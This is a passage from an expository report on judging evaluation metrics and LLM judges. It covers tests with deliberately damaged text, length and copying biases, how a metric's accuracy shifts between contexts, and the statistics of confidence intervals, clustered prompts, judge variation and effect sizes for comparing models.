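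These figures probably make the metrics look somewhat worse than they are. A fifth of the pairs is only 24, and the human scores came from 100 summaries per system, so some of the human judgements on close pairs were probably wrong. Even a perfect metric would have disagreed with those. Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting more human judgements on close pairs, which is sensible, but the main attraction of known-gap tests is that they don't need human judgements.

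### Do damaged texts pick the same metrics as people?

*LLM as a Meta-Judge* is the most direct test of whether artificial gaps can replace human ratings. It uses a language model to rewrite reference texts at six levels of damage. Level 0 is a paraphrase, level 2 leaves out a detail, level 3 changes a name or date to a plausible wrong one, and level 5 is a fluent but completely false answer. A good metric should give lower scores as the level rises.

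The researchers calculated two rank correlations for each metric. One compares its scores with the damage levels, reversed so that higher is better, and the other compares its scores on real outputs with human ratings. They then correlated the two lists. If $r^{\text{syn}}$ is the list of correlations with damage and $r^{\text{hum}}$ the list of correlations with people, the *meta-correlation* is

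$$MC = \rho\left(r^{\text{hum}}, r^{\text{syn}}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Take four invented metrics:

| Metric | Correlation with damage levels | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two columns give the same order except that A and B swap places, so the meta-correlation is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every number in the right-hand column were a tenth as large. A high meta-correlation therefore shows that tests on damaged text rank the metrics in a similar order to human ratings, but not that any of the metrics is good.

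The study used 28 versions of seven automatic metrics. These are the meta-correlations when the prompt included examples of each level of damage (a "few-shot" prompt):

| Task | Damage by Llama 4 Scout | Damage by Llama 3.3 70B | Damage by Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Summarising news | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
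| Translating Czech to Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Translating English to Czech | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Translating English to Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Without examples in the prompt, Qwen reached 0.96 for questions in Czech and in Slovak. For these questions, the method seems a good substitute for human ratings. Rewording the damage instructions for the Czech questions in five ways made little difference.

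The researchers point out that the high figures for Czech to Ukrainian are partly an accident. The standard ROUGE software discards most Cyrillic letters, so its scores for Ukrainian text are almost meaningless. All four versions of ROUGE came last on both lists, which would produce a meta-correlation of 0.37 even if the other 24 metrics were in random order. But the other metrics also agreed between the two lists. Leaving ROUGE out of the published results lowers the figure for Llama 4 Scout only from 0.945 to about 0.91.

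The researchers attribute the weak English–Czech results to the competing systems all being good, which makes them hard to rank. They expected systems to be easier to rank in languages with less training data, such as Icelandic, because the output would vary more. The Icelandic figures were no better, so this explanation is at best incomplete.

Summarisation is more worrying, because the result depended heavily on which model did the damage. The metric that correlated best with human ratings of summaries, at 0.71, was a version of METEOR, which matches words and their variants. Its correlation with Llama 3.3's damage was only 0.30. A version of BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, came first on the damaged summaries with 0.61, although its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.55. This may be because the human raters had counted how many facts from a reference summary each summary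 contained, which is different from noticing a false fact. But Qwen's damage gave 0.83 against the same ratings, so the way a model carries out the instructions must matter too. An evaluator without human ratings would not have known whether to trust Llama or Qwen. The researchers accept that a new task may need a small set of human ratings to check the method.

The correlations with human judgments are also for single outputs, so they are weak evidence about how well the metrics rank whole models. None of the 28 metrics was an LLM judge, so the study doesn't show whether people could pick the right judge by testing candidates on damaged text.

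### When a word counter passes

A larger model usually writes better answers than a smaller one from the same family, but its answers may also be longer, more fluent and formatted differently. A metric can pass a size test by measuring any of these. Suppose experts rate four models from one family, and a useless metric just counts the words in their answers:

| Model | Average words per answer | Expert rating |
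|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 120 | 41 |
| 8 billion parameters | 180 | 55 |
| 30 billion parameters | 240 | 66 |
| 70 billion parameters | 310 | 74 |

The word counter puts all six pairs in the right order, and its scores have a 0.99 correlation with the expert ratings. Suppose a buyer then uses it to compare two models from different companies. Both average 240 words, so the counter gives them the same score, although experts would rate one at 72 and the other at 58. If a third company's excellent model answers in 150 words, the counter ranks it below both.

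Contrasts based on training checkpoints or damage can have the same flaw. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, imagine a test set containing only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would do extremely well on it without measuring anything else about quality. Comparing a later checkpoint with an early one that can barely form a sentence would be a similarly easy test.

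They also found a real counterpart to the word counter in density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from an article. Summaries that copy long passages are less likely to contain false statements, so density is a crude guide to accuracy. Across all pairs of 16 summarisation systems, density ranked the more accurate system higher 81% of the time. Two metrics trained to detect false statements, DAE and FactCC, did so 80% and 79% of the time.

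The best modern systems were accurate without copying much. Among these, density was right on only 40% of pairs and both trained metrics on 38%, which is worse than chance. DAE's scores also correlated more strongly with density (0.76) than with human ratings (0.38). Durmus and colleagues then trained a metric to ignore density, and it was right on 85% of all pairs and 59% of the hard ones. This is good evidence that the original metrics had relied on copying, and that designers can partly correct the problem once they have identified it.

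### Contrasts that a bad metric would fail

Adding more pairs of large and small models would not expose the word counter, because the larger model may write more in every pair. The evaluator needs pairs that differ in something other than size. One example is a normal model and a copy told to pad its answers with irrelevant sentences, where the better model writes less. Another is two models that differ in factual accuracy but write answers of similar length.

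Even two kinds of planted error can produce different rankings of judges. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, asked seven LLM judges to choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. The judges' ranking on detecting omitted qualifications was nearly the reverse of their ranking on invented facts (rank correlation −0.86). On a set of difficult items, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right more often overall than Claude Haiku 4.5 (90% against 81%) but less often when the error was an omission (59% against 71%). The ranking for omissions is less certain, because the judges' scores on those difficult items differed by only 14 points for omissions, compared with 80 for invented facts. But an evaluator who tested only for invented facts could easily have picked the wrong judge for medical advice, where leaving out a warning may be the main danger.

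Li and colleagues also used matched pairs, in which the two answers are as alike as possible apart from the error. They made a second version of each pair with the wrong answer about twice as long, and a judge got credit only for choosing correctly in both versions. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would choose the wrong one in every padded pair.

If exact matching is impossible, an evaluator can balance the pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. These judges tended to prefer the more informative answer whether or not it was right. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were more than 65% accurate. When the researchers discarded pairs until the more informative answer was wrong in half of those left, accuracy fell to just above chance.

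A regression can estimate which of several whole models would win if their answers were equally long. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one version, which separates a judge's preferences into the effects of the model's ability, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. But the adjustment can remove some real quality along with the bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, LLM judges favoured longer responses by 17.3% and people favoured them by 12.9%. People may share the judges' bias, or the longer responses may have been more useful.

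Evaluators should also include contrasts that ought to produce no difference, such as rephrased answers or the same model entered twice under different names. Passing such a test is not enough either. The main study in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) passed every check with cloned answers but missed both of its strict standards for usefulness. *Penalizing Length* (2025) describes a more informative design for translation metrics, which separates text that is longer because it contains more correct content from text that is merely wordier.

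Testing a metric on progressively smaller quality gaps can show where it stops working. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) paired the best passages for a search query with unacceptable ones, and then with passages closer in quality. The judges declared more ties as the gap narrowed but seldom preferred the worse passage. When they chose a winner, even the least accurate judge was right more than 85% of the time. A judge like this would miss small differences between models, which is less harmful than reversing them.

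The damage in each answer has to become subtler as the gap shrinks. Replacing 5% of a strong model's answers with a weak model's would turn a 40-point gap into a 2-point one, but any metric that scores the weak model lower on average will also score this mixture lower, given enough prompts. The test would show how many prompts the evaluator needs, but not whether the metric can score a slightly worse answer lower.

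Finally, evaluators can run deliberately bad metrics through the same test. Dilanni and Deutsch took their sentinels from Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024), who found in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* that WMT's method of ranking metrics favoured those trained to imitate human ratings. They warned that the leading metrics might depend on accidental patterns in their training data. For a known-gap test, the word counter would be a good sentinel. If the word counter passes, a serious metric's pass is weak evidence that the metric measures more than length.

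A constant grade can be a useful comparison. On one dataset in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), giving every answer the same grade was more accurate than using any of five versions of a judge called Jev. A constant grade can't rank anything, so raw accuracy is misleading here too.

### Accuracy in one context and another

A metric that passes well-designed tests on one set of models may still fail on another. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, illustrate this with three invented metrics. The numbers show how often each metric orders a pair correctly in contexts X, Y and Z, which could be early, middle and late versions of a model:

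| Context | Metric A | Metric B | Metric C |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Metric C is the best choice for context Z even though it has the worst average, and metric A, which ties for the best average, would mislead anyone who used it there.

Deviyani and Diaz tested whether real metrics behave like this by damaging outputs from many systems and measuring how often each metric scored the damaged copy lower. They measured this separately for each context in machine translation, speech recognition and ranked lists of recommendations. For translation and speech, they applied four randomly chosen kinds of damage to each output, because a single kind can be unfair to a particular metric. For example, swapping two words never changes ROUGE-1, which ignores word order.

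The metrics' accuracy changed significantly with the context in all three tasks. Their ranking also changed in translation and recommendation, but hardly at all in speech recognition. Deviyani and Diaz suggest that speech recognition metrics all measure much the same thing because a recording usually has one correct transcript. Most tasks people now give language models are more like translation, in that they have many acceptable answers.

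Some of the changes in accuracy may come from the damage rather than the metrics. Removing a word from a good translation does obvious harm, but an already garbled translation is hard to make clearly worse. Changes in how the metrics rank against each other are stronger evidence, because all the metrics scored the same damaged texts. Deviyani and Diaz acknowledge that a very good system would rarely leave out a word, so this kind of damage may not represent the errors that separate good systems.

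LLM judges' rankings also change between benchmarks. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, 11 of the 21 judges moved by four or more places, although Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed near the top. Some of this movement means little, because the judges' kappas were all within 14 points of one another on MT-Bench, compared with a 60-point range on JudgeBench, so small differences could change the MT-Bench order.

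Some properties of judges carry over between datasets better than others. Li and colleagues found that the judges least affected by answer order on one benchmark were usually the least affected on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 across six benchmarks. The effect of length was less predictable in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Judges became less accurate as outputs grew longer on three of its six datasets, but on another they did best with outputs of moderate length. A judge's accuracy on short answers therefore can't predict its accuracy on reports.

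A ranking is most at risk when the judge grades some models' answers more accurately than others'. In simulations for *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), two models differed in true accuracy by 5 percentage points, and the judge graded one model's answers more reliably. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the judge's errors introduced a bias that grew with the difference in reliability. When that difference was large, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the uncorrected one. An evaluator who measures a judge's errors on a known pair and applies the correction to new models takes the same risk, and needs some correct labels for each new model to avoid it.

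## When is a small difference more than noise?

Suppose a developer has tested a metric thoroughly and trusts it to rank models. In the running example, model A scores 72.0 and model B scores 70.5, a lead of only 1.5 points. If repeating the evaluation could easily put B ahead, that lead is a poor reason to release A.

A repeat can differ from the original in several ways, and each can change the scores:

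| Source of variation | What changes in a repeat | What reduces the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Another 400 prompts of the same kind | More prompts |
| Sampling of answers | New answers to the same prompts | Several answers per prompt |
| Judge and auditor | A different model grades the answers or plays the user | Several judges or auditors |
| Training seed and checkpoint | Training starts from other random numbers, or stops at another step | Several training runs or checkpoints |
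| Language or task | Norwegian instead of English, or summaries instead of advice | More languages or tasks |

An evaluator estimates how much a score might vary by changing something and measuring how far the score moves. The estimate leaves out variation from anything held fixed. If one judge graded every answer, the spread of the scores doesn't show how another judge would have graded them. More data would help with this only if it included grades from other judges.

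### The uncertainty in 1.5 points

The standard calculation covers the first two sources in the table. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains it for language models. It treats the prompts as a random sample from a much larger set the evaluator could have used.

The 400 per-prompt differences between A and B have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the delta is therefore

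$$SE = \frac{15}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.75$$

This figure already includes the randomness in the answers, because each difference depends on the answers A and B happened to give. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 ± 1.96 × 0.75, or 0.03 to 2.97. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with new prompts, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true average difference.

Zero lies outside the interval, so most researchers would call the lead statistically significant, though an interval just 3% wider would include zero. The results also fit a true lead of almost 3 points about as well as they fit no lead.

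Before collecting any data, the developer could have worked out whether 400 prompts were enough. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a test would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a test that wrongly finds a difference between equal models 5% of the time, it is

$$MDE = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times 0.75 = 2.1$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% rate of false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. Turning the formula round gives the number of prompts that the developer would need to detect a true difference of 1.5 points:

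$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 15}{1.5}\right)^2 = 784$$

With 400 prompts, a true lead of 1.5 points would reach significance only about half the time. A measured lead must exceed 1.47 points to be significant, and the leads that do would average about 2.1 points. A developer who announces improvements only when they are significant will therefore tend to overstate them.

A small test can also miss a real difference between A and B. With 100 prompts, the minimum detectable effect is 4.2 points, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that they are equally good.

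### Using the same prompts for both models

The standard error of 0.75 depends on both models having answered the same prompts. Suppose each model's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so that each average has a standard error of 1. If $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts, the standard error of the delta is

$$SE = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

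With a correlation of 0.72, the standard error is 0.75. If A and B had answered different sets of 400 prompts, the last term would be zero and the standard error would be 1.41. The interval would run from −1.3 to 4.3. As with human ratings, the difficulty of the prompts cancels out only when both models answer the same ones.

Many published comparisons lose this advantage by giving each model its own error bar. A's bar would run from about 70 to 74 and B's from about 68.5 to 72.5. Because the bars overlap, a reader could easily conclude that the test found no difference. Miller recommends publishing the difference, its paired standard error and the correlation, because a reader can't calculate the last two from the models' averages.

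The developer can also ask each model for several answers to every prompt. Suppose that 150 of the 225 units of variance in the differences (15 squared) come from randomness in the answers, and 75 come from prompts that really do suit one model better. With $K$ answers from each model,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{75 + 150/K}{400}}$$

Sampling five answers per prompt would lower the standard error to 0.51 points and the minimum detectable effect from 2.1 to 1.4 points. Even an unlimited number of answers would lower the minimum only to 1.2 points, because the 400 prompts would still be a sample.

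Averaging several answers per question seems to help a good deal in practice. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with paired scores, randomness in the answers usually contributed more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between models that solve about half the problems has to reach 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing and averaging together reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks with right and wrong answers, so the balance between the two sources of noise may be different for an LLM judge's grades.

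Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to remove randomness from scores. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly between 0 and 1 from question to question. The variance of a single score is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the questions and 1/6 from random answering. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from the questions. Every rerun gives the same score, but that score is no better as an estimate for new questions, and averaging several answers to each question can no longer improve it.

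### Prompts that come in groups

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write several questions about one passage or produce many versions of a problem from one template. A model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which accounts for how much scores in the same group rise and fall together. For an Anthropic model on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the ordinary standard error of 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only slightly larger than the ordinary one (0.51 against 0.46).

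When all groups are the same size, a simpler formula shows what is happening. If each group has $m$ prompts, and the differences between A and B have a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, the ordinary standard error has to be multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the developer wrote the 400 prompts from 40 templates, ten from each, and $\rho$ is 0.2. The multiplier is 1.67, so the standard error rises from 0.75 to 1.25 and the interval becomes −1.0 to 4.0. That interval includes zero, so A's lead is no longer significant. The 400 prompts give about as much precision as 143 independent ones.

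*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a much larger effect on a single model's score when test problems share templates. The problems came from GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in school mathematics questions. When each test had 100 problems from 100 templates, the standard deviation of the model's score across tests was 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% intervals were just as narrow for the ten-template tests, and only about half contained the true score.

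Grouping mattered less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of choosing them at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Two tasks from the same project have less in common than two versions of one mathematics problem.

Clustered methods need enough groups to estimate how much groups differ. When Qiu estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. That rose to about 95% when the correlation within projects was estimated from other models' earlier results on the same benchmark and the ordinary interval was widened accordingly. Evaluators who keep per-prompt results from past models already have the data to do this.

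### When the test set is very small

The 1.96 in these intervals comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well only when there is enough data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to using it for the small, specialised benchmarks that have become common. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, is the result that justifies the normal distribution here.)

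In simulated tests where each answer was right or wrong and each model's true accuracy was known, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. When a model answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For a model that answers all of 20 questions correctly, the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, gives a far more believable range of 84% to 100%.

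Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in clustered and paired comparisons, including the clustered method that Miller recommends. For these comparisons, they prefer Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of possible accuracies and update it with the results. They set no minimum number of questions because the right number depends on the data.

In the running example, 400 scores spread over a 100-point scale are probably enough for the normal approximation. But A could also lead by 1.5 points if A and B tied on 392 prompts and B scored 75 points lower than A on each of the other eight. The developer would then be estimating the frequency of a rare failure from eight cases, and the approximation would be much less trustworthy.

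### What ten reruns can show

Gautam and colleagues used their Norwegian audit to compare two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 scenarios. They ran the whole audit ten times for each model. Borealis scored 42.3 out of 100 with 12 billion parameters and 43.7 with 27 billion, a gain of 1.4 points. The standard deviations across the ten runs were 4.4 and 5.0, respectively.

Gautam and colleagues concluded that the improvement had levelled off, noting that the gain was smaller than either standard deviation. Those standard deviations are too strict a yardstick, because they describe how much one run varies, and an average of ten runs varies less. The standard error of the difference is

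$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4.4^2}{10} + \frac{5.0^2}{10}} \approx 2.1$$

The conclusion is the same here, since 1.4 is well below 2.1. But a gain of 4.5 points would have been more than twice the standard error while still being smaller than the larger standard deviation.

The same calculation works for the other comparisons. The intervals below use a multiplier slightly above 1.96 because there are only ten runs per model:

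| Comparison | Difference | Standard error from reruns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borealis 27B minus Borealis 12B | 1.4 | 2.1 | −3.1 to 5.8 |
| Borealis 1B minus Gemma 1B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 to 2.0 |
| Borealis 4B minus Gemma 4B | 14.2 | 1.0 | 12.0 to 16.3 |
| Borealis 12B minus Gemma 12B | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 to 11.4 |
| Borealis 27B minus Gemma 27B | 6.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 10.7 |

Reruns therefore support the claim that Borealis is safer than Gemma at every size except the smallest. They don't support the claim that the largest Borealis is safer than the next largest, although a gain of several points is still possible.

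Every rerun used the same 36 scenarios, so these intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of scenarios. The results by subject suggest that this choice matters. Between 12 and 27 billion parameters, Borealis gained 4.0 points on public-sector scenarios and 3.1 on language, but lost 1.3 on healthcare and 0.3 on safety. More healthcare scenarios could have turned the overall gain into a loss.

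The published averages are not enough to calculate this uncertainty, but a hypothetical example shows how large it could be. If Borealis's true lead over Gemma at 27 billion parameters varied between scenarios with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of 36 scenarios would add a standard error of 15/6 = 2.5. The standard error from reruns is 2.2, and more reruns would reduce only that part. Together, the two give a standard error of 3.3, which widens the interval for the 6-point lead to between −0.5 and 12.6.

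Gautam and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their claims to a fixed set of 36 scenarios, for which reruns are the right test. An agency can do the same if it cares only about those scenarios. If it wants to know how the models will handle the public's questions, it is treating the scenarios as a sample and has to account for sampling uncertainty.

### A different judge, a different winner

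A statistically significant lead can reverse when the judge changes. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench and graded all the answers from 1 to 10. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Flash by 0.47 points when GPT-5.2 was the judge, but lost by 0.17 when Gemini 3 Flash was. Both leads are statistically significant if the only uncertainty counted is from sampling questions and answers. Three different models came first, depending on which of the five was the judge.

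More questions would have made each of these contradictory results look more certain. Leaving out some smaller terms, the variance of a delta with $n$ prompts and $J$ judges is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}}{J}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{judges}}$ measures how much A's lead varies from judge to judge. A judge that is equally strict with both models adds nothing to it. Suppose it is 2 points in the running example. With one judge, the standard error of the delta is 2.1 instead of 0.75, and collecting 40,000 prompts would lower it only to 2.0. Five judges and the original 400 prompts would lower it to about 1.2.

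Having five judges grade everything is expensive, so Zhu and colleagues rotate them, giving each an equal share of the grading. They compared rotation with a single judge that gave the same total number of grades, five per question. The single judge's top model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials, compared with 20% for rotation. On MindEval, which tests mental-health support, four of the five judges ranked all the models in the same order, so the choice of judge affected the ranking much less. Rotation can't remove a bias that all five judges share.

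*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured several sources of variation at once on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included the variation from such choices.

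These figures are for scores rather than differences between models, so they include the judges' general strictness, which a comparison between models would cancel out. They also apply only if the evaluator wants a conclusion that would hold for other judges. Messing notes that the wider intervals are too cautious for someone interested only in a fixed panel of judges. A developer can reasonably leave judge variation out of the error bar, but should then name the judge and claim only that model A leads under that judge.

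In tests where one model (the auditor) plays the user, that model needs the same treatment, because Gautam and colleagues found that changing the auditor also changed the scores noticeably.

### Other languages and other training runs

A model that leads in one language may trail in another. Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025), in *From tests to effect sizes*, tested four models on the same reading questions in several languages. Resampling the questions and answers within a language typically moved a model's score by 0.7 to 1.5 points, while its scores across languages had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points. Some of that variation affects all the models alike, but the gaps between models also changed. Clarus-7B and Gemma 2 9B were about 9 points apart in both English and German, but the model that led in English trailed in German.

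Gautam and colleagues saw a similar reversal in safety scores. Qwen3.5 models scored 21 to 45 points higher on English scenarios than on Norwegian ones, while Gemma 3 models scored 10 to 22 points higher on Norwegian scenarios. The scenarios also covered different subjects, so language may not fully explain the reversal. In either case, a narrow interval from English tests would not have helped a Norwegian buyer.

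Randomness in training doesn't matter to a buyer choosing between two finished models, but it does matter to a developer testing whether new training data is better, because one good run may have been lucky. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores of models with a billion parameters varied by 1.7 percentage points on ARC Challenge, a science test, over the last 30 checkpoints of training. A gap of 1.5 points between two training methods could therefore depend on when each run stopped.

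Developers often plot scores throughout training and trust a method that stays ahead. Wang points out that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so a long lead can still depend on a lucky choice of questions. In one comparison on 500 programming tasks, method B was ahead throughout training, but its paired lead was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging five neighbouring checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors, so in that case the lead was real, and the analysis of single checkpoints had too little statistical power to detect it.

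### Signal and noise

Developers can't afford to train a large model on every dataset they are considering, so they train small models and hope that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Heineman and colleagues asked which benchmarks are reliable enough for this purpose.

They define *signal* as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score $\bar m$:

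$$\text{signal} = \frac{\max_{j,k}|m_j - m_k|}{\bar m}$$

*Noise* is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, also divided by their average. The researchers chose checkpoints because they require no extra training. To check this choice, they trained ten models from different random starting points and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints generally varied more between these runs too.

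The test used models trained on 25 different collections of text, which form 300 pairs. *Decision accuracy*, a form of pairwise accuracy, is the share of these pairs that the small models put in the same order as models with a billion parameters did on the same benchmark. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

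Three invented benchmarks show why both parts are necessary:

| Benchmark | Range of scores | Standard deviation between checkpoints | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40 to 42 | 0.1 | 20 |
| Y | 30 to 50 | 4 | 5 |
| Z | 40 to 40.1 | 0.05 | 2 |

Y has the most signal, but a model's score on it can easily change by several points from one checkpoint to the next. Z has the least noise, but the models' scores on it are so close that even this noise can reorder them. X is the most useful for choosing training data, although it has neither the most signal nor the least noise.

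Changing the metric can greatly increase the ratio. For Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Heineman and colleagues replaced the share of correct answers with a measure of the probability the model gives to the correct solution. The ratio rose from 1.9 to 88.6. Decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90% when they used models with 150 million parameters to predict the order of the larger ones. Models that small solve hardly any of the problems, so their accuracy is mostly noise. However, giving a high probability to a written solution is a different skill from finding one.

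The noise in this ratio also excludes variation from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint is tested on the same ones. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios improved decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, but a test with fewer questions and subjects may be worse at predicting performance on new questions and subjects.

A wide spread of scores also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures quality. One terrible model increases the signal without making the best models easier to separate. A low signal-to-noise ratio can be a useful warning. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But a benchmark can have a high ratio and still measure the wrong thing. If some training data makes models wordy at every size, the word counter that passed the size test could have a high ratio, and its ranking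 of small models could predict its ranking of larger ones almost perfectly.

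## When is a small difference large enough to matter?

Suppose further testing confirms that model A's 1.5-point lead over model B is not due to chance. The developer still has to decide whether the lead matters. A and B may be almost equally good. The metric may be insensitive, so a large difference in quality changes its scores only slightly. Or A may be much better on a few prompts and no better on the rest, so the average hides a difference some users would notice immediately.

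The right decision depends on which explanation is correct. If the models are almost equal, the developer can release the cheaper one. If the metric is insensitive, the developer needs a better metric before choosing. If A is much better at a few things, the choice depends on how often users ask for them.

### Telling the explanations apart

Two checks help most. The developer can average A's lead separately for each kind of prompt, and can use the metric to score models or answers that differ by a known amount:

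| Explanation | A's lead on different kinds of prompt | Scores for pairs with a known difference |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are almost equal | Small everywhere | Far apart |
| The metric is insensitive | Small everywhere | Close together |
| A is better on a few prompts | Large on some, near zero on others | Far apart |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and an insensitive metric can also hide a large lead on a few prompts.

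A would lead by 1.5 points overall if, on average, it scored 15 points higher than B on 40 of the 400 prompts and the same on the other 360. The developer might not notice this from the 400 individual differences, which vary by about 15 points. But if the 40 prompts were all about tax, the average difference for that subject would make the lead obvious.

The developer has to choose the groups without looking at the scores. Even if A and B were equally good, the 40 prompts with the largest leads for A would show an average lead of about 26 points by chance.

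WMT chooses inputs that are likely to separate the systems. For WMT25, the organisers picked difficult texts in three of the subject areas, using a model that predicts difficulty from the source text alone (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). People rated only the half of the inputs that the systems had translated most differently. This makes good use of the raters' time, but it probably makes the gaps larger than they would be on ordinary text. If two systems did equally well on the unrated half, a 4-point gap in the ratings would be a 2-point gap over the whole test.

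An evaluator can check whether a metric is insensitive by damaging some answers and measuring how far their scores fall. Metrics use different scales, so comparing these drops across metrics requires a common unit. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) standardises the drops separately for each metric, which shows which errors affect that metric most. But the usual way of standardising also subtracts the metric's average drop, so a metric that hardly responds to any error can look as responsive as one that responds strongly to all of them. Dividing the average drop by the typical change after a harmless rewrite would preserve this difference in responsiveness.

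Another possible check is to compare how widely an LLM judge's scores and human raters' scores vary on the same outputs, as *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) does. If people consider some answers excellent and others poor while the judge gives them all nearly the same score, the judge is probably insensitive to differences in quality. A wide spread in the judge's scores is less informative, since a metric that counts words can have one too.

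### One lead, several effect sizes

A standardised effect size is the lead divided by the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. Here, a lead of 1.5 points and a standard deviation of 15 give an effect size of 0.10. If the differences follow a normal distribution, A scores higher than B on about 54% of the prompts.

This is the paired form of Cohen's *d*. The ordinary form divides by the standard deviation of each model's own scores, which is 20 points here, and gives 0.075. If the two models' scores have a correlation of $r$ across prompts, the two forms are related by

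$$d_{\text{paired}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}} = \frac{0.075}{\sqrt{2(1-0.72)}} = 0.10$$

Researchers use several other measures, and the same 400 prompts give a different number for each:

| Measure | What it describes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's *d* | Lead divided by the spread of each model's scores | 0.075 |
| Paired *d* | Lead divided by the spread of the per-prompt differences | 0.10 |
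| AUROC | Chance that a random answer from A outscores a random answer from B | 0.52 |
| Eta-squared | Share of all variation in scores that comes from the choice of model | 0.0014 |
| Partial eta-squared | The same share after removing differences in difficulty between prompts | 0.010 |

A table of published effect sizes can therefore be misleading if it mixes these measures. The two kinds of eta-squared differ by a factor of seven here for the same scores. Both also depend on which models are tested, because adding one very poor model would greatly increase the share of variation due to the choice of model.

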